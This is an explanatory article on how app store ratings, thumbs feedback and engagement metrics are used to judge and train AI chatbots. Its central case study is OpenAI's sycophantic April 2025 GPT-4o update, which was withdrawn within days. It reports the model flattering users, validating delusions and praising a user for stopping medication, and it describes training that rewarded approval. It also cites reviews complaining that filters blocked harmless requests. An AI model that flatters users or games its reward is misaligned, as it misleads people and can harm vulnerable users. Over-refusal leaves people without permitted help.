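# User ratings and app store reviews as evidence of AI product quality

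## What user ratings measure and how AI developers use them

User ratings are the judgments people give of a product during or after use. For AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, they include stars and written reviews in an app store, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks under an answer, and choices between two answers shown together. "Approval" means favourable ratings. Companies also treat how often people return as a rating, though users don't intend it as one. These signals are inexpensive to collect, plentiful, and come from people using the product for their own tasks. Companies use them to sell chatbots, decide which version to release and train the models.

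A rating records a user's reaction to an answer, and that reaction may not match the answer's quality when the user has no way to check the chatbot's claims.

### Four signals

A store rating is the one-to-five-star score, with or without a written review, that a user leaves in Apple's App Store or Google Play. Users can leave one after a day or after two years, and it in effect records how they feel about the whole app, including its price, login screen and crashes as well as the chatbot's answers. *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*, Google's help page for developers, lists nine common topics under which Google groups reviews, and none of them covers whether the app gives true answers. The topics are design, privacy, sign-up, battery and data use, speed, stability, uninstalls, updates and ease of use.

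A chatbot company can also change the model without releasing a new version of the app, because the model runs on the company's own servers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the model GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so an average of that year's star ratings combines ratings of several versions.

Thumbs data are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users give to single answers or conversations, usually within seconds of reading. They come closer to measuring whether the user liked the answer. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation around a click, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the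 company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it, after removing the link to the user's identity.

The usual summary of thumbs data is the positivity rate, the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up. If users rate 20 of 1,000 conversations and 15 of those 20 get a thumbs-up, the positivity rate is 75%, and the 980 unrated conversations don't affect it.

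In a side-by-side choice, the company shows a user two answers to the same prompt, and the user picks the one they prefer. Paid raters often do the same job. This method is useful because a harsh grader and a generous one can make the same choice, but one answer is still chosen when both are wrong.

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, such as daily active users, session length, or messages sent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as the next day or week. These metrics cover every user, including the great majority who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without asking their opinion. People may return because the chatbot is useful, out of habit, or for company. Developers can also make engagement itself a goal. In October 2025, OpenAI executives aimed to raise ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to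 a New York Times report that Gizmodo relayed.

### How Apple and Google collect and display store ratings

Both stores allow each user one rating per app, which the user can later change. Users usually rate an app only when asked, and the developer chooses when to ask.

On Apple's devices, an app requests a standard rating window and the system decides whether to show it. Apple's *RequestReviewAction* sets the limit at three times in 365 days. People who have already rated the app on that device see the window again only for a new version, and only after more than a year. The limit may not always hold, since in a thread on Apple's developer forum, *requestReview() prompting repeatedly*, a developer relayed one user's complaint of a prompt roughly every day. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises developers to ask "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction", such as when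 they complete a task. The sample code in Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* waits until a person has finished a three-step process four times. Apple's reason is that experienced users give better feedback, which is plausible, but people who give up before then never see the window.

Google also wants developers to wait until a user has seen enough of an app to judge it, and it limits how often the rating prompt appears without committing to a fixed number. It is stricter on one point, forbidding developers to ask the user any question before or during the request. Google's examples include "Do you like the app?" The rule is probably meant to stop developers from screening users and sending only satisfied ones to the store.

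The two companies differ more over old ratings. If an app has 10,000 ratings that average 4.6, and a bad new version draws 1,000 ratings that average 3.0, the lifetime average falls only to about 4.5. Google therefore weights the public score towards recent ratings and shows the lifetime average only to the developer, unless the app has very few ratings. A new version does not restart the score. According to Google's help page for users, *Ratings & Review on the Play Store*, the store still shows the lifetime number of reviews, so 4.6 stars beside a count of two million is a score weighted towards recent ratings, not a simple average of all two million.

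Apple lets developers decide whether to reset an app's summary rating when they release a new version. According to Apple's *Reset an app summary rating*, the reset applies worldwide and cannot be undone, written reviews stay up, and the product page carries a notice until enough new ratings arrive. Apple recommends using the reset sparingly because having few ratings may discourage buyers. Developers have no reason to reset a rating that is better than the new version deserves.

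Apple shows a separate summary rating for each country or region, and its *Ratings and reviews overview* specifies that a rating counts where the customer originally got the app. Google began showing country-specific ratings to phone users in November 2021 and planned separate ratings by device type for the following year. In *Making Ratings and Reviews better for users and developers*, Google Play product managers Grinsted, Lin and Koh (2021) explained that a bug in a single country had been lowering an app's rating everywhere. They also confirmed that Google considers ratings when it decides which apps to feature and where to place them, so ratings affect who finds an app. Google holds new ratings back for around 24 hours while it checks for suspicious activity.

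Both stores now summarise reviews automatically. Apple first filters out spam, profanity and fraud. One language model then breaks each remaining review into single points, another groups the points by topic, and a third writes a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters, which Apple refreshes at least once a week. The system favours popular topics, with some allowance for balance and freshness, and picks points that fit the app's overall rating. This works for common complaints, such as battery drain, but a rare and serious one, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, would be unlikely to appear in the summary. Google's version, under the heading "Users are saying", began to appear widely in October 2025, as Android Authority's *New Play Store summaries save you from skimming app reviews* (2025) reported.

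### Three uses

The oldest use of ratings is to inform buyers. A rating helps a buyer if the people who left it resemble the buyer and used roughly the same product that is now on offer. A bad choice usually does little harm, because a disappointed user can delete the app.

Before launching a model, OpenAI puts it through offline evaluations, which run on fixed prompts without live users, and through safety checks and hands-on sessions with its own experts. It then runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new version, and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of users on the old one. A proper A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so harsh raters turn up about equally often in both groups, and a gap between the groups most likely comes from the versions themselves. The test can therefore give a trustworthy comparison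 even though the absolute level of thumbs ratings means little, but the ratings still measure only what users liked.

The remaining use of user ratings is training. Developers can turn user approval into a reward signal, a score that makes a model more likely to produce highly scored answers. This changes how the model answers everyone, including people who never rated anything, whereas stars only inform buyers and launch decisions only choose between existing versions. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then uses them to judge the result is evaluating the model using the same measure it was trained on.

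### From a thumbs-up to a reward signal

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate ideal responses to prompts, written by humans or existing models. User approval normally enters training at the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

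The obstacle is that users have clicked only on answers they have already seen, while reinforcement learning needs scores for enormous numbers of new ones. So developers train a second model to stand in for the users. A preference model learns from human choices between answers and then scores new answers in place of people. In the standard version it gives each answer a number $s$, and training tunes the numbers so that

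$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

matches the choices people made. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that about 73% of people should prefer A, and a lead of two points about 88%. Where developers have single clicks rather than pairs, they can train a similar model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

AI developers were building models to predict user ratings before ChatGPT. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system that predicted the scores users of Amazon's Alexa gave to conversations. It used 23 features of the dialogue and was trained on only 4,340 conversations. According to a footnote, leaving out the dialogues nobody had scored introduced "a significant bias". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a scoring model for Meta's assistant, Meta AI, trained on a much larger set of a million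 conversations, in 100,000 of which users had given a "love" reaction.

Some developers use feedback to choose among a chatbot's replies without retraining the chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a system for the companion app Chai in which the chatbot drafts several replies, a scoring model rates them and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The scoring model was trained on data from 50 million partial conversations, which recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating. Developers can thus use engagement metrics as a reward signal in the same way as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

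Chatbot companies rarely rely on one signal. OpenAI weighs whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them, and the relative weights can change which answer scores higher. For example, an accurate but dull answer might score 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight, the accurate answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. At equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

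### Sycophancy and Goodhart's law

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. Suppose a user pastes in a short story whose ending contradicts its first page and asks, "Is it ready to send out?" A sycophantic chatbot replies, "It's stunning. Send it tonight," instead of pointing out the contradiction. The user may well give that reply a thumbs-up, because they rate it before any editor has read the story. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI uses the term for more than flattery, including replies that fuel anger or urge impulsive actions.

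Approval is a proxy for quality, meaning a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. Proxies are unavoidable, and OpenAI calls its own offline evaluations a proxy. But a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a developer who wants more stars can fix the app, but asking for ratings when users are happier may also raise the average without improving the app.

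How much damage this does depends on how strongly developers optimize for the measure. An A/B test optimizes weakly because it chooses between only two versions, which leaves little room to exploit the measure's flaws. Reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly because it repeatedly shifts the model towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including answers it rates highly by mistake. Meta AI's scoring model gave high marks to warm, empathetic messages, many of them farewells, so a chatbot trained heavily on that score alone would probably produce many warm farewells. The scoring model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. For these reasons, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* judged it likely to be useful only for tone and style.

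## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, approved by test users and withdrawn within days

OpenAI trained its April 2025 ChatGPT update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then launched it largely because test users liked it. Within about a week of the launch, the company published two accounts of what went wrong. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI has released almost none of the underlying numbers, so much of the story relies on what the company and its staff chose to tell.

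### Admiring emails in March

The first sign of trouble was a wave of emails that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received in March 2025 from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They felt better understood by the chatbot than by any human being, and believed that it was explaining the deepest secrets of the cosmos to them. Altman passed the messages on to a few senior colleagues and asked them to find out what was happening. The users would presumably have given the app five stars, but a star rating or a click would not have included the details that concerned OpenAI's leaders.

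On 27 March, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to a version that staff called GG. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described it as feeling more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative". The developer Simon Willison noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025) that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

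By this time OpenAI was also paying close attention to how often people came back. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Some colleagues objected because they had always judged their work by how impressive the technology was and didn't see why usage mattered. OpenAI had also relied on user preference before, when it announced a new version of GPT-4o in August 2024. It said users tended to prefer the new version in its experiments, but admitted that it could not describe exactly how the answers differed.

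### What OpenAI knew before launch

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave those to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. OpenAI and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these results:

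| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test: preference | Which answers users liked | Users preferred HH |
| A/B test: return rate | Whether users came back daily | More likely to return |
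| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations | Some felt that it was "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy evaluation | OpenAI had none in its launch process | No result |

Four employees are the source for the preference and return results. OpenAI has confirmed only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It has not disclosed how many users took part, how long the test ran or how large HH's lead was.

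The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which talks to each candidate model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The employees' account makes the launch harder to excuse, though both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

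OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy. Its public guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, already prohibited it, and Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not added that work to its launch checks. The good offline test results were therefore weak evidence that the update was not sycophantic.

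OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model that had tested well because some experts had a bad feeling about it. The company released it, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) is fairly forgiving. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check, most of them good, and points out that researchers learn to trust measurements over gut feeling.

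That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a hundred measurements of other things are not evidence about sycophancy. The A/B results also didn't really contradict the testers, because users could easily prefer a model that flatters them even if it seems off to someone who knows what to look for.

### Four days in public

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI published no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). By Saturday, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

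Complaints spread over the weekend on X and Reddit, mostly as screenshots. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) collected several. One user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." The writer Tim Urban pasted in chapters of his manuscript and felt "like Mark Twain" afterwards. VentureBeat (2025) described a widely shared Reddit post in which ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reproduced a mocking post dated 27 April and mentioned a more worrying screenshot, in which the chatbot appeared to express pride in a user for coming off medication.

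Screenshots are poor evidence of how common a fault is. People post the most striking ones, and some of these users were baiting the chatbot, including one who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. But anyone could see from a screenshot what the model had written, which OpenAI's summary figures left out.

Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, acknowledged in a Reddit question-and-answer session that some users liked the new personality and found it creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming and design. Others changed their minds, including the reporter Sharon Goldman (Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). She had asked for feedback on an outline and read that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If she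 had rated the first of those answers when she read it, she might well have given it a thumbs-up.

On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he still saw "some very good parts". Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording before and after. In his version, which Goldman reported, the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the earlier model, GG, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had GG back and that paying users would follow. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o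 update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduced his post.

It isn't clear how much ratings contributed to the reversal. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It hasn't revealed whether the positivity rate fell that weekend. A sharp drop would mean that the thumbs data did detect the problem, but too late, while a steady rate would mean that the data missed a fault thousands of people could see as the screenshots spread.

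Nobody appears to have published ChatGPT's app store ratings from before and after the update, or a collection of dated store reviews about it. The average rating would probably have moved very little anyway, since the update was fully available for only about four days.

Counts of one-star reviews can react much faster. In *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), the app analytics firm Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's one-star reviews on Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday 28 February 2026, then doubled on Sunday. Sensor Tower linked the surge to OpenAI's deal with the Department of War, so it reflects anger at the company more than a judgment of ChatGPT's answers. Similar daily counts for late April 2025 would help show whether ordinary app users shared the annoyance expressed on X and Reddit.

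### Why test users liked it

The journalist Kelsey Piper compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that won taste tests but set off a customer revolt when Coca-Cola introduced it in 1985. In a post that Nolan quoted, Piper guessed that users usually prefer a flattering answer when they see it beside a plainer one, but come to hate flattery when every answer contains it.

This explains the preference result better than the return rate. People in the HH group of the A/B test presumably got flattering answers all the time, and they came back more often. Perhaps the test ended before they tired of the flattery, or perhaps most users never tired of it and the complaints came from a minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the hatred of HH to OpenAI's "most vocal users", which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. A longer test would solve the problem if the first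 explanation is right, but if the second is right, it might make the problem worse by giving the flattering model more time to build up its lead.

An average can also hide harm to a few people. Later in 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10,000 people had tried HH in the A/B test, about seven would have been in that group. Even if the model had confirmed the delusions of all seven, the average would hardly have changed, and those who enjoyed the confirmation would have raised it.

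### How thumbs data changed the training

According to OpenAI, the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT carry information about a user between conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

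Because training follows the combined score, changes that pass tests separately can still fail together. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer 2 points ahead of a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal cuts that lead by 1.5 points, and a second change, such as a new mix of training data, cuts it by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put it 0.1 points behind, and the model learns to flatter. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and real changes may not simply add up.

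Lambert infers from OpenAI's description that the company trained a model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He suspects that this model was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one. This is plausible, since adding praise to an answer is easier than making it more accurate. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably arises when that person judges the answer.

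### How much the thumbs were to blame

On the Monday after the launch, OpenAI teams examined how they had made HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in The New York Times. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, gave a similar reason, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May spread the blame over several changes, each of which "may have played a part".

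All these accounts include user feedback among the causes. It remains unclear whether feedback alone would have been enough. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a version with every change except the thumbs signal and see how much it flattered people. OpenAI hasn't published the results of any such test.

The new signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI added it in the April update, but Altman's complaint about the "last couple of" updates also covered GG, which came out on 27 March. Older uses of feedback may have contributed, since OpenAI describes thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The admiring emails also suggest an earlier cause, because most of those that arrived in March probably concerned versions before GG.

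The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). OpenAI fixed the prompt on Sunday night but still replaced the whole model the next day, which suggests that new instructions weren't enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave a likely reason in remarks that The Decoder reported: once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a prompt can't simply remove it.

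Lambert disagrees with respected people in the field who suspected that OpenAI had wanted a flattering chatbot all along and retreated only because of the backlash. He says that keeping users hooked "isn't remotely on their radar" for the people he has talked to who train models' behaviour at the leading companies. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with an interest in the answer, although Lambert knows the work well.

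Even if he is right about the trainers, OpenAI chose among the finished candidates partly by how many people came back each day. Choosing this way can give a company a more addictive chatbot without anyone intending to build one.

Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had cut the time it spent on safety testing. Those changes may have made mistakes more likely in general, but more time for the existing tests would not have helped in this case, because none of them measured sycophancy.

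After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the main omission and argues that OpenAI should use these ratings only to assess models, never as a reward in training.

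### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described GG as more balanced than HH. It didn't go back further, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. So ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily users returned to a version that Altman had also called sycophantic. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found "little evidence that anything was actually fixed".

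GG had been the default for four weeks without provoking comparable complaints before HH replaced it. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted that people were talking about HH because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If so, public complaints reliably reveal only clumsy flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to flatter may only teach it to avoid flattery that people will notice.

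Over the following months, some people who spent many hours a day with ChatGPT became seriously unwell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, and the newspaper doesn't tie each one to a particular version of the model. But a user who comes back every day because of a delusion raises the return rate as much as one who comes back for help with homework.

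### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University worked with Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, to compare the two models, and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found the new model cold, and a few felt that they had lost a friend.

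OpenAI had planned to remove the old model. Within days of the protests, Altman brought it back for paying customers, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". In an October memo to staff about competition and growth, Turley warned that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

Users had ordinary reasons for this attachment besides flattery. OpenAI (2026) later reported that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to move creative work to another model. A model can be warm without agreeing with everything. OpenAI used the feedback when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be.

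On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report several hundred million, which would make the group several times larger.

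The 0.1% that OpenAI announced is also slightly misleading. Altman had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most of the users in OpenAI's calculation could not have chosen it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority.

The minority was vocal. When Altman appeared on a live podcast in early February, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. One admirer wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Some users began building their own replacements through OpenAI's API, which gives outside developers access to its models and still offered GPT-4o.

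Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot might help isolated people practise social skills, and that some users might now grieve as they would for a friend. OpenAI retired the model on schedule. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT tailored to particular tasks.

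## The case for judging AI products by their users' verdict

OpenAI kept using ratings and return rates after the April 2025 update, and people who defend the practice have good reasons. They argue that people who use a chatbot for their own work or amusement can usually judge better than anyone else whether it helps them, and that a company that stops using their feedback has little to go on but its own guesses.

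Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, holds a strong version of this view. When a host of the technology podcast BG2Pod asked which measure he optimizes for, such as paying subscribers or daily users, Turley chose long-term retention alone, because he thinks people still coming back after three months is the sign of lasting value. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a similar reason for tracking return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

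### Users know what they came for

A developer can see what a user typed but often not why. According to *Nick Turley*, a set of notes on Turley's interviews, he thinks nobody can work out the uses of an AI product in advance. *Lessons from Nick Turley* quotes him making the same point on Lenny's Podcast in August 2025: "you won't know what to polish until after you ship".

App reviews support judging AI products by their users' verdict. *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) quotes a user who called ChatGPT "my new personal trainer and guitar teacher". A dyslexic user praised a transcription app for taking notes they struggled to take themselves. Another user went back to an ordinary voice assistant because the AI one, when asked to turn on a fan, replied with a history of fan technology. These users know at least as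 well as any outside expert whether the notes helped or the fan came on.

Users can know what they want from an answer without knowing whether they got it. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine knows why they are asking, but can't tell from a confident reply whether the number is right. The argument that users know their own needs is therefore strong for speed, tone, entertainment and tasks with a visible result, but much weaker for facts that users ask about because they don't know them.

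### Real tasks, at little cost

Fixed tests cover only what their designers thought to include. OpenAI acknowledged after the rollback that it can't predict every issue, and that with subtle changes, such as in tone or style, "real-world use helps us spot problems". Public leaderboards such as LM Arena have a similar appeal because visitors write their own prompts.

Users care about more than the text of an answer. When the companion app Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, the average conversation became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made it 6% shorter. A test that scored only the wording of those replies would have missed the difference. One ChatGPT reviewer complained that a voice button had replaced the button for stopping an answer, which no test of the model's answers would find either.

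User feedback also arrives constantly and costs little. OpenAI built ChatGPT partly to get it, according to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of one of his interviews. Until then the company had mostly reached the public through other developers' apps, so feedback came second-hand and changes to the model could break those apps. Lenny's Newsletter reports that TikTok comments became one of the team's main sources of user research in ChatGPT's early days.

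Ratings are worth collecting because they cost little, but that is a weak reason to trust them. A positivity rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 ratings and about one point with 10,000. But if flattery raises the rate by five points, it does so at any sample size, and more data would only make the company more confident in the inflated figure.

### Letting adults choose

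The argument from autonomy is that adults may decide for themselves what they enjoy and find useful, whether or not they are good judges. Anyone who wants to override them must therefore show that they are mistaken or that someone will be harmed, and a designer's distaste isn't enough.

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, keep using the company's technology. Many Replika users had fallen in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it risky to let Replika continue. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, it was planning to allow adults to have erotic conversations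 with ChatGPT.

Ordinary complaints about filters give the argument some support. AlMulla and colleagues read a sample of reviews about content rules. Of the reviews about censorship, 23% contained complaints that filters often blocked harmless material. One user had triggered a filter by typing "hi". Of the users who raised adult content, 67% found the restrictions excessive, and 19% asked for a setting that would let adults turn them off. A company that dismissed all these complaints as requests for harmful content would have missed a real defect.

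The argument from autonomy is weaker when people don't know what they are choosing. A writer who takes a chatbot's praise as an honest opinion hasn't chosen flattery, even if they rate the answer highly. The argument also applies to adults, and some reviewers are children. One reviewer of the homework app Gauth, a 14-year-old with dyslexia, asked for a button that would read questions aloud.

Even where respect for individual choice is a good reason to defer to users, it is a better argument for settings, such as a control for warmth, than for giving everyone the version with the highest average rating. If 60% of users prefer a very warm chatbot and the company gives that version to everyone, it overrides the preference of the other 40%.

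### What 676,066 reviews reveal

Star ratings show only how satisfied a user was, while written reviews can explain why. To study these explanations, AlMulla and colleagues collected about 2.8 million Google Play reviews in September and October 2024, covering 186 apps that generate text, images, music or other content. They excluded reviews from before 2022, then discarded more than half of the rest because they were three words or fewer or too generic, such as "I love it", using a language model to help identify the generic ones. This left 676,066 reviews of 173 apps.

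A language model then identified the ten main topics in each category of app and assigned one topic to each review. Two of the researchers judged whether the assigned topics fitted, and in the setup they adopted, 91% did. They checked only five of the 11 app categories, and their initial judgments agreed only moderately, which makes the figure less certain. It also measures only whether the topics fitted the reviews, not whether the reviewers were right.

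These are the largest topics, with their average ratings:

| Topic | Reviews | Average stars |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulties | 99,621 | 2.2 |
| Pricing and other ways of making money | 85,756 | 2.3 |
| User interface and experience | 80,827 | 4.5 |
| AI performance (accuracy, speed, understanding) | 61,071 | 4.0 |
| Usefulness for particular tasks | 56,505 | 4.8 |
| Quality of generated content | 44,594 | 3.6 |
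| Content rules and censorship | 27,521 | 2.9 |
| Emotional connection with the AI | 25,142 | 4.8 |

Only about 35% of the reviews were mainly about the AI. Another 27% were about crashes or prices, and these had some of the lowest ratings. A buyer who reads the reviews can often tell whether a low score reflects poor answers or an expensive subscription.

Reviews about AI features averaged 4.1 stars, and other reviews averaged 3.3. AlMulla and colleagues conclude from this gap that developers must add generative AI to stay competitive. That conclusion is too strong, because the other reviews include most of the complaints about crashes and bills, and people rarely write reviews to say that an app doesn't crash.

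Changes over time are harder to interpret. Reviews about the quality of generated content averaged 4.5 stars in the first half of 2022 but 3.3 in the second half of 2024, although the technology was improving. AlMulla and colleagues read samples from three periods and concluded that users had become more demanding. Early reviewers were amazed that the apps worked at all, and some gave five stars while reporting badly drawn faces. Later reviewers tried harder prompts, and more of them took off a star for each disappointment. People may also have been reviewing different apps, which could explain part of the fall.

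If the researchers are right, star ratings from different years aren't comparable, since a product rated 3.3 in 2024 may be better than one rated 4.5 in 2022. The same finding also gives some support to user judgment, because it suggests that users learn from experience and are harder to impress with a poor AI image once they have seen many.

The reviews about content rules show that users can report problems a developer's own tests might miss. Between late 2022 and early 2024, the share reporting that harmful material had got past the filters fell from 15% to 3%, while the share complaining that filters interfered with normal use rose from 6% to 30%. A team that tested only whether its filter blocked harmful material would have seen progress. Each sample contained only about 100 reviews, so small changes mean little, but the rise from 6% to 30% is probably real.

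### Complaints about invented facts

Users sometimes notice when a chatbot says something false. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched app reviews for reports of hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical outputs that a model presents as sound. They began with about three million reviews of 90 AI apps from Apple's and Google's stores, written between 2022 and 2024. Keyword searches reduced these to about 20,000, and an algorithm then picked the most likely candidates. Two researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations.

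Wrong facts made up 38% of the confirmed reports, nonsensical or irrelevant answers 25%, and invented details (such as sources that don't exist) 15%. The 350 reviews averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting a hallucination. This suggests that users give much lower ratings when they notice falsehoods. But the algorithm gave extra weight to suspicious reviews with one or two stars, so part of the gap comes from how the researchers found the reviews.

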